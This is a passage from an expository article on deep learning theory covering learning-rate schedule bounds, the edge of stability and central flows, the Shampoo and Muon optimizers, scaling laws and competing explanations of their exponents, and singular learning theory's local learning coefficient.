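where γ is the base learning rate that multiplies the whole schedule. The term *A* reflects the distance *D* from the starting point to the minimum and shrinks as the steps add up. The term *C* reflects the jumping and grows with the largest gradient size *G*. For 50,000 steps and the best γ, the bound is about 3.5*DG*/√*T* with a constant learning rate, 2.2*DG*/√*T* with a cooldown over the last 20% of the run, and 2.0*DG*/√*T* with a linear decay over the whole run. The constant schedule has an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of *T*, and the cooldown removes it.

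The bound may succeed because, if *G* is constant, the schedule determines the shape of the best curve, and changing *D* or *G* only rescales it. Schaipp and colleagues found that the sudden drop largely disappeared from the bound when they let the gradients shrink towards zero. Gradients in network training also stay large, because of noise in small batches or sharp corners in the loss. A theory that includes this property might predict the curve even though its other assumptions are false, just as |*x*| reproduces the drop without resembling a network. But Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why the match is so close, and their language models used AdamW rather than SGD.

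The bound matched loss curves that had already been measured, and it also gave new predictions for models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. If an engineer has tuned a run of 50,000 steps and wants to make it twice as long, the bound implies that the learning rate should fall to 52.5% of its original value after the original constant phase. For a run four times as long, it should fall to 37.5%. Lowering the rate this way reduced the final loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving it unchanged. With the rate unchanged, matching that improvement would have taken 6% to 7% more training.

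The bound also implies that the best base learning rate for linear decay is about twice the best rate for a 20% cooldown. The ratio in experiments on the smaller model was almost exactly as predicted, and switching to linear decay reduced that model's loss from 2.966 to 2.954. These advance predictions succeeded with no constants fitted to the outcome, though the gains were modest and the models small.

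The theory also implies that the best base learning rate falls as 1/√*T*. However, Yang and colleagues reported inaccurate extrapolations, which suggest that no single power law holds over a wide range.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate also affects which parts of the loss landscape training can reach. Consider the loss *L*(*x*) = ½*Sx*², whose curvature is *S* everywhere. Its slope is *Sx*, so a step of gradient descent gives

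$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta S x_t = (1-\eta S)\,x_t$$

*x* shrinks towards zero only if 1 − η*S* lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature *S* must be below 2/η. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies *x* by −0.5 and training converges. At 210, each step multiplies *x* by −1.1, and after 50 steps *x* is more than a hundred times as large.

For a network, the relevant curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and four co-authors reported that when they trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness usually rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there. Textbook analyses assume that it stays below 2/η throughout training. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over the long run. They called this regime the edge of stability. Other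 researchers had seen parts of it since 2018, and no existing theory explained why training didn't diverge.

Alex Damian and two co-authors gave an explanation, self-stabilization, in a paper published in 2023. Suppose that the weights oscillate around a point *w* along the direction *u* of greatest curvature, and are currently a distance *x* from it. Expanding the gradient one order further than usual gives

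$$\nabla L(w + xu) \approx \nabla L(w) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(w)$$

The middle term drives the oscillation. The last term is the gradient of the sharpness, so each step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, more strongly as the oscillation grows. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down, the sharpness rises again and the cycle repeats.

When several directions oscillate at once, the exact motion becomes chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, published at a conference in 2025, therefore described only the average path. The middle term averages to zero because *x* is positive as often as negative, which leaves

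$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

Here σ² is the average of *x*², and the formula gives the only value that keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η. The theory relies on observation for that plateau, but no other part of it is fitted to the run.

Across six architectures, including a vision transformer and a convolutional network, the central flow generally stayed close to the weights in real training, while the usual approximation, which ignores oscillation, drifted away. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. In this theory, raising the learning rate speeds up training and lowers the limit on sharpness, so gradient descent avoids sharp regions without the explicit penalty that sharpness-aware minimization adds.

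The derivation is not rigorous, and it covers only full-batch training without momentum. The match gets worse at high learning rates, with ReLU neurons, and often with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The experiments used small networks because the flow takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues don't explain why sharpness rises. They offer the flow as a tool for understanding optimizers, and engineers don't train with it.

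### Shampoo and Muon

The same analysis suggests one reason adaptive optimizers work. Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSprop and then removed the part that reduces curvature. Without that part, training moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and progressed more slowly. This explanation came more than a decade after RMSprop was introduced. Theory contributed more to the design of some newer optimizers.

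Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers. Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced in 2018, also uses correlations between its rows and between its columns. If *G*ₜ is the matrix of gradients at step *t*, the update is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, L^{-1/4}\, G_t\, R^{-1/4}, \qquad L = \sum_{s\le t} G_s G_s^{\top}, \quad R = \sum_{s\le t} G_s^{\top} G_s$$

Shampoo started from AdaGrad, a 2011 method derived from guarantees for convex problems. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, the full version of AdaGrad would need a table of a trillion numbers, whereas Shampoo needs two tables of a million numbers each. Gupta and his co-authors also proved a guarantee for Shampoo on convex problems, so theory shaped the method from the start. In 2024, a version of Shampoo won one of the two divisions of AlgoPerf, a public contest for training methods, and was about 28%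 faster than the baseline.

In September 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed out that Shampoo becomes much simpler if *L* and *R* include only the current gradient. The gradient can be written as *G* = *USV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* contain directions and *S* their strengths. The simplified update is −η*UV*ᵀ, which moves the weights equally far in a direction of strength 10 and one of strength 0.1. Among all updates with a spectral norm of at most η, this one reduces the loss fastest to first order. If the limit applies to the largest entry instead, the best update is −η times the sign of each gradient entry, which is Adam without its running averages.

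Keller Jordan and collaborators turned this idea into Muon later that year. Muon applies the update to a running average of gradients and approximates *UV*ᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, whose coefficients Jordan tuned by experiment. It first attracted attention in a public competition to train a small language model quickly, where it improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35.

Large developers soon adopted Muon. Moonshot AI reported in February 2025 that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same loss, after its engineers added weight decay and rescaled the updates. Moonshot then used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, and had to limit the attention scores because they grew too large. Z.ai reported using Muon for GLM-4.5. Developers therefore changed how they trained large models partly because of a theoretical idea, although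 they needed experiments to make it work at scale.

Researchers dispute how much faster methods like Muon are than AdamW. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared carefully tuned optimizers in 2025 and found that these methods were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

Simon and colleagues count theoretically motivated optimizers among the ways theory has begun to help practitioners. But the derivation of Muon gives the best update only under the spectral norm, and it doesn't show that this norm suits neural networks better than others. Researchers don't even agree on why Adam outperforms SGD. Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that Adam's advantage grows with batch size, which suggests that better handling of noise is not the main reason.

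## Scaling laws and the theories that try to explain them

Scaling laws are probably the results about deep learning that developers use most, and they came from experiments. A scaling law for data usually has the form

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha}}$$

where *D* is the number of training examples or tokens and *B* is a constant. *E* is the irreducible loss, which no amount of data removes, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The other term is the reducible loss. With an exponent α of 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data. With an exponent of 0.5, it takes only four times as much. Laws of the same form relate the loss to the number of parameters *N* and to the computing budget *C*.

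### Measuring the exponents

Theorists had predicted the shape of these curves but not their steepness. In the early 1990s, Shun-ichi Amari and others used statistical mechanics to derive power laws with exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on the problem. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, then measured the curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time. They trained models on subsets of each dataset, roughly doubling the size each time, and searched for the best model at each size. The error followed power laws, but with exponents of only 0.07 to 0.35.

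For German–English translation the exponent was 0.128, so halving the error would take about 225 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues also fixed the model size to match the theory's assumptions more closely, but the exponents for the two sizes they tested were 0.36 and 0.30, still well short of 0.5.

Better architectures and optimizers lowered the curves without making them steeper. On the translation curve, an architecture that cut the error by 10% would help about as much as training on 2.3 times the data.

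In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI reported similar laws for language models. The loss fell as a power law in model size, dataset size and computation, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents were 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for dataset size. The balance between width and depth had little effect on the loss.

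Those values are low partly because the fits omitted the irreducible loss, *E*. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted six models from the open Pythia family with and without *E*, and omitting it nearly halved the exponent. Published exponents near 0.1 and near 0.35 can therefore describe rather similar models.

### Dividing a budget between size and data

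Training a language model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, *C*, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best number of parameters grows as *C*^0.73 and the best number of tokens as *C*^0.27. Someone with 100 times the computation should therefore use 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as many tokens. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025).

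This advice was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

At the best split, a 1% increase in size lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data. Combining that condition with *C* = 6*ND* gives

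$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,\alpha_D/(\alpha_N+\alpha_D)}$$

The two exponents are nearly equal, so model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the computation, both should be about ten times as large.

To test this, the group trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The table applies the formula to both models, using constants that Barkeshli and colleagues refitted to the original measurements.

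| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | About 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.051 | 0.082 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.131 | 0.074 |
| Total | 1.999 | 1.973 |

Although the predicted difference was small, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Chinchilla was also several times larger than any model used in the fit, so this was a successful advance prediction from an empirical law.

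Researchers still disagree about where the earlier calculation went wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolation from models that had not finished training. But Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both results with the same small transformers by including or excluding the parameters that store word embeddings. These parameters make up a large share of a small model, so excluding them understates its size and makes the best size seem to grow too fast. Other causes may matter more in deeper networks.

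The newer law is also inexact. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data behind it and found the published confidence intervals implausibly narrow. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size, the squared error fell by a factor of six and the data exponent varied from about 0.3 to 0.6. Some improvement was inevitable because separate curves have many more constants, but a single exponent for all sizes is evidently an approximation.

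Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a standard rule of thumb. As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, it is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers now often train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

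### The GPT-4 forecast

Shortly after OpenAI started training GPT-4, its engineers forecast the model's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they fitted

$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + c$$

to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, without looking at any partial results from the large run. The forecast was highly accurate, although the three fitted constants had to hold over four more orders of magnitude. OpenAI published the forecast only after the run, so its date rests on the company's word.

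Theory did not supply *a*, *b* or *c*. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws that guide the use of computation among the ways theory has begun to help practitioners, but they also class these laws as empirical. Theory may have helped the GPT-4 forecast indirectly, since a smooth curve requires good settings at every size and hyperparameter transfer is one way to find them.

### What might determine the exponent

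*Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that experimenters measured the exponents before theorists tried to explain them. A good theory would help developers a lot, because if they knew what made an exponent small, they might be able to increase it.

One explanation is geometric. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that a network's inputs lie near a surface with *d* dimensions, and that the network approximates a smooth function on this surface piece by piece. The temperature network is the case *d* = 1. With twice as many bends, its straight pieces can be half as long. A straight piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to the square of its length, so the error falls to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth, which is an exponent of 4. On a surface with *d* dimensions, halving the width of every piece takes 2 to the power *d* times as many pieces,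 and the exponent is

$$\alpha_N \approx \frac{4}{d}$$

An exponent of 0.1 therefore corresponds to 40 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation on artificial data whose dimension they could vary.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended this reasoning to data, because extra examples also cover the surface more finely. They distinguished this case from a simpler one, in which the network is already close to what it would learn from infinite data and the remaining error shrinks as 1/*D* for any dataset.

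The geometric theory is hard to test on language because text has no obvious dimension. The size exponent of 0.076 from 2020 would require about 53 dimensions, but the exponent of 0.347 that Barkeshli and colleagues obtained from the Chinchilla data would require about 12.

Kernel regression gives a second explanation for power laws. With *n* examples, it learns roughly the *n* components of the target with the largest eigenvalues. If the target's squared coefficients shrink as 1/*i*^(1+*r*), the error from the unlearned components is proportional to *n*^(−*r*). Mathematicians had derived exponents of this kind by 2007, a decade before the Baidu measurements. In many cases the eigenvalues depend on the dimension of the data, so this explanation overlaps with the geometric one. But kernel regression assumes fixed features, and Vyas and colleagues found that the error of an ordinary network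 fell faster than that of its kernel.

Eric Michaud and three co-authors proposed a different picture, the quantization model, in 2023. They suppose that what a language model learns comes in discrete pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or a rule of grammar, and that training acquires the most frequently needed ones first. Suppose that the *k*th most common quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*). A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has a reducible loss of about

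$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{1+a}} \;\propto\; n^{-a}$$

If the number of quanta that fit in a network is proportional to *N*, the size exponent is *a*. If a network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum to learn it, a dataset of *D* examples is enough to learn only about *D*^(1/(1+*a*)) quanta, so the data exponent is *a*/(1+*a*).

This model explains how a particular skill can appear suddenly at some size while the average loss falls smoothly, and theorists have proved that it holds in some simple settings. But it also predicts that the data exponent is always lower than the size exponent. A refit of the Chinchilla data gave 0.347 for size and 0.367 for data, whereas the model predicts 0.258 for data from that size exponent.

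In 2025 Yizhou Liu and two co-authors proposed an explanation based on superposition. Language models seem to represent many more features than a layer has dimensions, so the directions that encode them must overlap. Two random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. This interference adds a loss proportional to 1/*m*, almost regardless of how common each feature is. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, its parameter count grows roughly as *m*³, so the size exponent is about 1/3.

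That is close to 0.347 and required no tuned constant, although the result depends on how depth grows with width. It is still a retrodiction, because the Chinchilla measurements were already three years old. The other three explanations each contain a number (*d*, *r* or *a*) that can be chosen to match any measured exponent unless someone measures that number independently.

### Beating the power law by discarding data

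A theory of scaling could also be useful by showing how to get a better scaling curve. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues did this with a calculation for a linear classifier that learns to imitate another linear classifier. Once the classifier is roughly right, most new examples lie far from the boundary between the classes, where it already labels them correctly. It therefore learns less from each random example than from the one before, and its error falls only as a power law.

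Suppose we can rank the examples by their distance from the boundary and keep only the closest, which are the hardest to classify. Sorscher and colleagues derived that the error can then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, provided that the fraction discarded rises as the dataset grows. They also derived that when the initial dataset is small, it is better to keep the easiest examples, because the classifier must first locate the boundary roughly.

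They then tested the theory on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers and ImageNet, and the error fell faster than a power law as the pruned dataset grew. The theory had predicted this in advance, though the prediction and the experiments appeared in the same paper. Ranking the examples is the difficult part. Most of the ten ranking methods they compared worked poorly on ImageNet, and the best ones needed labels and a lot of computation, so they developed one that needs less computation and no labels.

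Developers of language models also discard most of the raw text they collect. But they generally choose their filters by experiment, and many of the filters remove bad text rather than easy text.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to predict a language model's scaling exponent from measurements of language. It predicted the exponent for data, using a theory of how much of the preceding text a model can make use of.

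A word affects the words that follow it, but the effect fades with distance. In a children's story, "Once" makes "upon" very likely as the next word, and a character's name makes the same name somewhat more likely twenty words later. To measure this, take every pair of tokens and calculate how much more or less often they occur *n* places apart than they would by chance. The strongest pattern in the resulting table has a size of about

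$$\text{strength at distance } n \;\propto\; n^{-\beta}$$

A dataset of *P* tokens gives these frequencies with random errors of about 1/√*P*. A model can therefore detect the relation at distance *n* only if *n*^(−β) is larger than roughly 1/√*P*. Solving for *n* gives the prediction horizon, the greatest distance at which earlier tokens are still useful:

$$n^*(P) \;\propto\; P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The theory also needs to know how much a longer horizon helps. Let *H*ₙ be the average uncertainty about the next token for someone who knows the previous *n* tokens and uses them perfectly. This uncertainty falls towards a floor *H*∞ as

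$$H_n - H_\infty \;\propto\; n^{-\gamma}$$

If a model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, its loss is close to the uncertainty at the horizon. Putting *n*\*(*P*) in place of *n* gives the scaling law

$$L(P) - H_\infty \;\propto\; \big(P^{1/(2\beta)}\big)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

With β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, for example, doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the reducible loss by 20%.

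Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). They trained transformers from scratch on subsets of different sizes. To make data the only limit on performance, they tuned the training settings and checked that larger models did no better. The table gives the measured exponents as 95% intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
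|---|---|---|
| β, from pairs of tokens | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, from uncertainty about the next token | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured on the 5 smallest subsets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured on the 8 smallest subsets | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured on the 12 smallest subsets | 0.149 to 0.175 | No measurement |

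The agreement is good, especially since nobody adjusted β or γ to match the learning curves. But on TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger subsets, and with twelve subsets it barely overlaps the prediction. The theory does imply a slowdown once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context length.

A more demanding test used a separate learning curve for each number *n* of preceding tokens. According to the theory, these curves should coincide if the amount of data is divided by *n*^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by *n*^γ. They nearly did on both datasets. For a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, however, the curves matched best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88, and Cagnetta and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy.

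They also checked the assumption that models learn quickly within the horizon. For distances of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its floor at a faster rate than that of the overall scaling law, as the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks.

The theory depends on training more than its formula suggests. β comes from counting tokens, but γ cannot be measured this way because the number of possible passages grows exponentially with their length. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from how the loss of their best-trained models fell as the models were given more context. The prediction therefore requires training a good model first, although the curve used to estimate γ is different from the one being predicted. For WikiText, the estimate of γ uses three points, and β describes only distances up to about 32 tokens because the correlations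 decay differently beyond that.

They also fitted the learning curves without subtracting an irreducible loss, so their exponents are not comparable with the 0.367 from the Chinchilla data. Theory and experiment should still match, because leaving the irreducible loss in lowers both the measured exponent and γ by about the same factor.

The horizons in these experiments were a few tens of tokens, while current models can process a hundred thousand or more. The models also made at least eight passes through their data, whereas developers of large models usually have too much text to train on it repeatedly. Cagnetta and colleagues say they don't know whether the theory holds at industrial scale. The theory also does not predict how loss depends on model size.

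### Power laws without power-law data

Cagnetta's theory derives a power law in the loss from power laws in the text, and the kernel and quantization theories also start from power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a network can produce a scaling law even when its data contains no power laws. They generated sequences from random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 random links. The data has no power laws because all the points have a similar number of links and the influence of a walk's starting point decays exponentially.

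When a two-layer transformer learned to predict the next point, its loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves had about 7 times the squared error for model size and 24 times for data. Counting how often each point follows each other point would give a data exponent of 1, so the transformer's loss fell more slowly with added data than it would with counting.

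They then made the data gradually more like language. The simplest version kept only the probability that one token follows another (bigrams). Small transformers generated the text for the more complex versions. Lower entropy means the next token is more predictable from the context.

| Training data | Approximate entropy | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigrams | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
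| Text from a 1-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a 2-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural language | 3.18 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

The size exponent fell as the data became more complex, while the data exponent hardly changed. All these models used μP. With the standard scaling of weights and learning rates, the size exponent for natural language was only about 0.35. Barkeshli and colleagues call the evidence for this difference preliminary. If the difference is real, the size exponent depends on how weights and learning rates are scaled as well as on the data, and μP may have effects beyond making settings transferable.

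This does not refute γ/(2β) as a formula for text, because the formula does not apply to a random walk, where the next point depends only on the current one and there is no horizon to extend. But a power law in the loss is weaker evidence for any particular theory than it seemed, since a network can produce one in at least two ways. Barkeshli and colleagues have not explained the exponents they found.

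### What a loss forecast leaves out

Even a perfect theory of these exponents would predict only the loss, not how well a model does the tasks people use it for. OpenAI also used smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but reported that other abilities were hard to predict. On one reasoning test, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

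The gap widened when developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems and receives rewards for good answers. The loss in a scaling law normally comes from the earlier stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the pretraining loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own measurements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from them that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. These figures describe a trend over time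 rather than a scaling law, because they combine the effects of larger budgets and better methods.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a combined index of many benchmarks started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. This acceleration came nearly two years before OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, and it roughly coincided with greater use of reinforcement learning.

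Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes his objections. Developers could change their training to worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of behaviour that departs from human intentions.

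Kaplan also objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison with the later o3, which scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

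## Singular learning theory

Networks with the same loss can work differently inside. Singular learning theory (SLT) therefore describes a network by a second number as well as its loss. This number, λ, measures how precisely training has to set the parameters to reach a given loss. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory with his students as a branch of Bayesian statistics, and published a full account in 2009. Since about 2020 a small group of researchers has applied it to neural networks, and many of them now work at the organisation Timaeus. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025), written by a Timaeus co-founder, presents the theory as a possible basis for interpretability and alignment.

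### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics often assumes that a model is regular, meaning that every change to its parameters changes its predictions. A straight line *y* = *ax* + *b* is regular, but the temperature network is not. Rescaling a neuron's weights, as in the earlier example about sharpness, doesn't change the network's predictions. If a neuron's output weight *a* is zero, its *w* and *b* have no effect. If two neurons are identical apart from their output weights, only the sum of those weights matters. Models like this are called singular, and many standard theorems don't apply to them.

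Rescaling is possible at almost every parameter setting, so alone it would only lower the parameter count by a fixed amount. The mathematician Daniel Murfet called such symmetries boring in a 2024 interview with Filan on episode 31 of the podcast AXRP. He said the theory is interesting because different solutions have different amounts of freedom. A temperature network that fits the readings with 3 of its 100 neurons has far more freedom than one that needs all 100.

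To measure the slack around a solution, take all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Two losses with two parameters each show the difference:

| Excess loss | Region where it is below ε | Area of the region | λ | λ ln *n* for *n* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
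| *u*² + *v*² | Disc | Proportional to ε | 1 | 13.8 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | Strip | Proportional to √ε | 1/2 | 6.9 |

In the strip, the loss does not change if *u* rises and *v* falls by the same amount. Halving ε halves the area of the disc but reduces the area of the strip by only 29%. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter setting whose loss is half as far from the minimum, which is one bit for the disc and half a bit for the strip.

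Each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ. A direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and one in which it stays constant adds nothing. A regular model with *d* parameters therefore has λ = *d*/2, and a singular model has a smaller λ.

### How a simpler solution can win

A solution's share of the Bayesian posterior depends on how well it fits the data and on how much volume surrounds it. For the region around a solution *w*\*, Watanabe's formula is

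$$F_n = n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + O(1)$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L*ₙ is the average loss on them, and *m* is a whole number that affects only a small term. *F*ₙ is the free energy, and a region whose free energy is lower by 1 has about 2.7 times the posterior probability.

Suppose that two solutions fit the data equally well, and that their surroundings look like the disc and the strip. With a million examples, their penalties differ by 6.9, so the strip is 1,000 times as probable as the disc under the posterior. With 100 examples, it is only 10 times as probable. The last term of the formula might also favour the disc, for example if the strip has a hundredth of the disc's prior weight. The two would then be equally probable at 10,000 examples, and the strip would be 10 times as probable at a million.

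More data can also favour the more complex solution if it is more accurate. Suppose the disc's loss is lower by 0.001 per example. With 1,000 examples, the total gain is 1, which is less than the disc's extra penalty of 3.5, so the strip has the higher posterior probability. With 10,000 examples, the gain is 10 and the extra penalty is 4.6, so the disc has the higher posterior probability. Such reversals are called Bayesian phase transitions.

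Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new examples is about λ/*n*. For a regular model this is *d*/(2*n*). With the 1.65 million parameters of the small Inception network and 50,000 images, the regular formula gives an excess loss of 16.5 nats, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a total loss of only 2.3 nats. An excess loss of 0.1 nats would require λ to be about 5,000, or 0.3% of the parameter count. A low λ could therefore explain why a large network generalizes, but researchers still have to show that λ is low.

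These formulas contain no fitted constants, and λ depends on the data and the solution, so they avoid the worst-case assumptions behind VC bounds. But they describe Bayesian learning with a fixed model and a dataset that grows without limit.

### Estimating λ for a trained network

Mathematicians know exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of model. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) lists low-rank regression, deep linear networks and some networks with one hidden layer as known cases, and derives upper bounds for others. The bounds match the known values when there is a single input, but can be higher than the true values when there are several.

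In 2023 Edmund Lau and four co-authors introduced a way to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), the value of λ around one trained solution. A computer adds noise to gradient descent so that the parameters wander around *w*\*, and records the average loss along the way. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss while wandering} - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

where a larger β makes the sampler avoid high losses more strongly. For the loss *u*², the sampler's values of *u* follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(2*n*β). The average loss is then also 1/(2*n*β), and multiplying by *n*β gives the correct λ of 1/2. A second setting, γ, pulls the parameters back towards *w*\* so that the sampler stays near the solution.

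Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, compared such estimates with known values. For a linear network with 100 inputs and outputs and a bottleneck of *r* neurons, the theoretical value is 100*r* − 0.5*r*². The best-fitting curve was about 87*r* − 0.43*r*², which has the right shape but is about 13% too low. Estimates for ordinary polynomials, which are regular models, were also too low. High powers of numbers below 1 are tiny, so the sampler may treat coefficients that barely affect the output as if they had no effect. This explanation is likelier than Lakkapragada's suggestion that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes some coefficients redundant, because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

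Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so researchers can check estimates at that scale only indirectly.

### Transitions in toy models and stages in transformers

The first convincing transitions came from toy models of superposition, tiny networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions. In two dimensions, the feature directions form regular polygons. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and four co-authors, including Lau and Murfet, calculated the losses of these arrangements and estimated their LLCs. As they increased the number of examples, the posterior moved to polygons with lower loss and higher LLC. Ordinary training passed through the same kinds of arrangement in the same general order.

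The free-energy formula had implied for years that Bayesian learning could jump in this way, but Murfet told Filan that his group had doubted the jumps would occur even in toy systems, because terms omitted from the formula might hide them. The formula therefore correctly predicted at least the kind of change to expect in Bayesian learning. It does not describe gradient descent, so expecting the same in ordinary training was a guess, though a successful one.

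A year later Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC while training transformers with about three million parameters, and used changes in its trend to divide training into stages. According to Carroll, a co-author, this method needs no prior knowledge of what the model is learning. A two-layer language model first learned which words tend to follow which, then learned longer phrases. It then formed an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that came after it will come next. Murfet said that most of the four or five stages were barely visible in the loss curve.

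The theory had given researchers a reason to look for stages, but it did not predict how many there would be, when they would begin or what the model would learn in each. The finding was exploratory, and Murfet said in 2024 that it was still unclear whether such transitions matter in very large models. The study was part of developmental interpretability, research on how structures form during training. Researchers later measured the LLC of one attention head at a time. This led them to a previously unknown circuit for recognizing common multi-word sequences, as Filan and Hoogland discuss in *38.2* (Filan, 2024).

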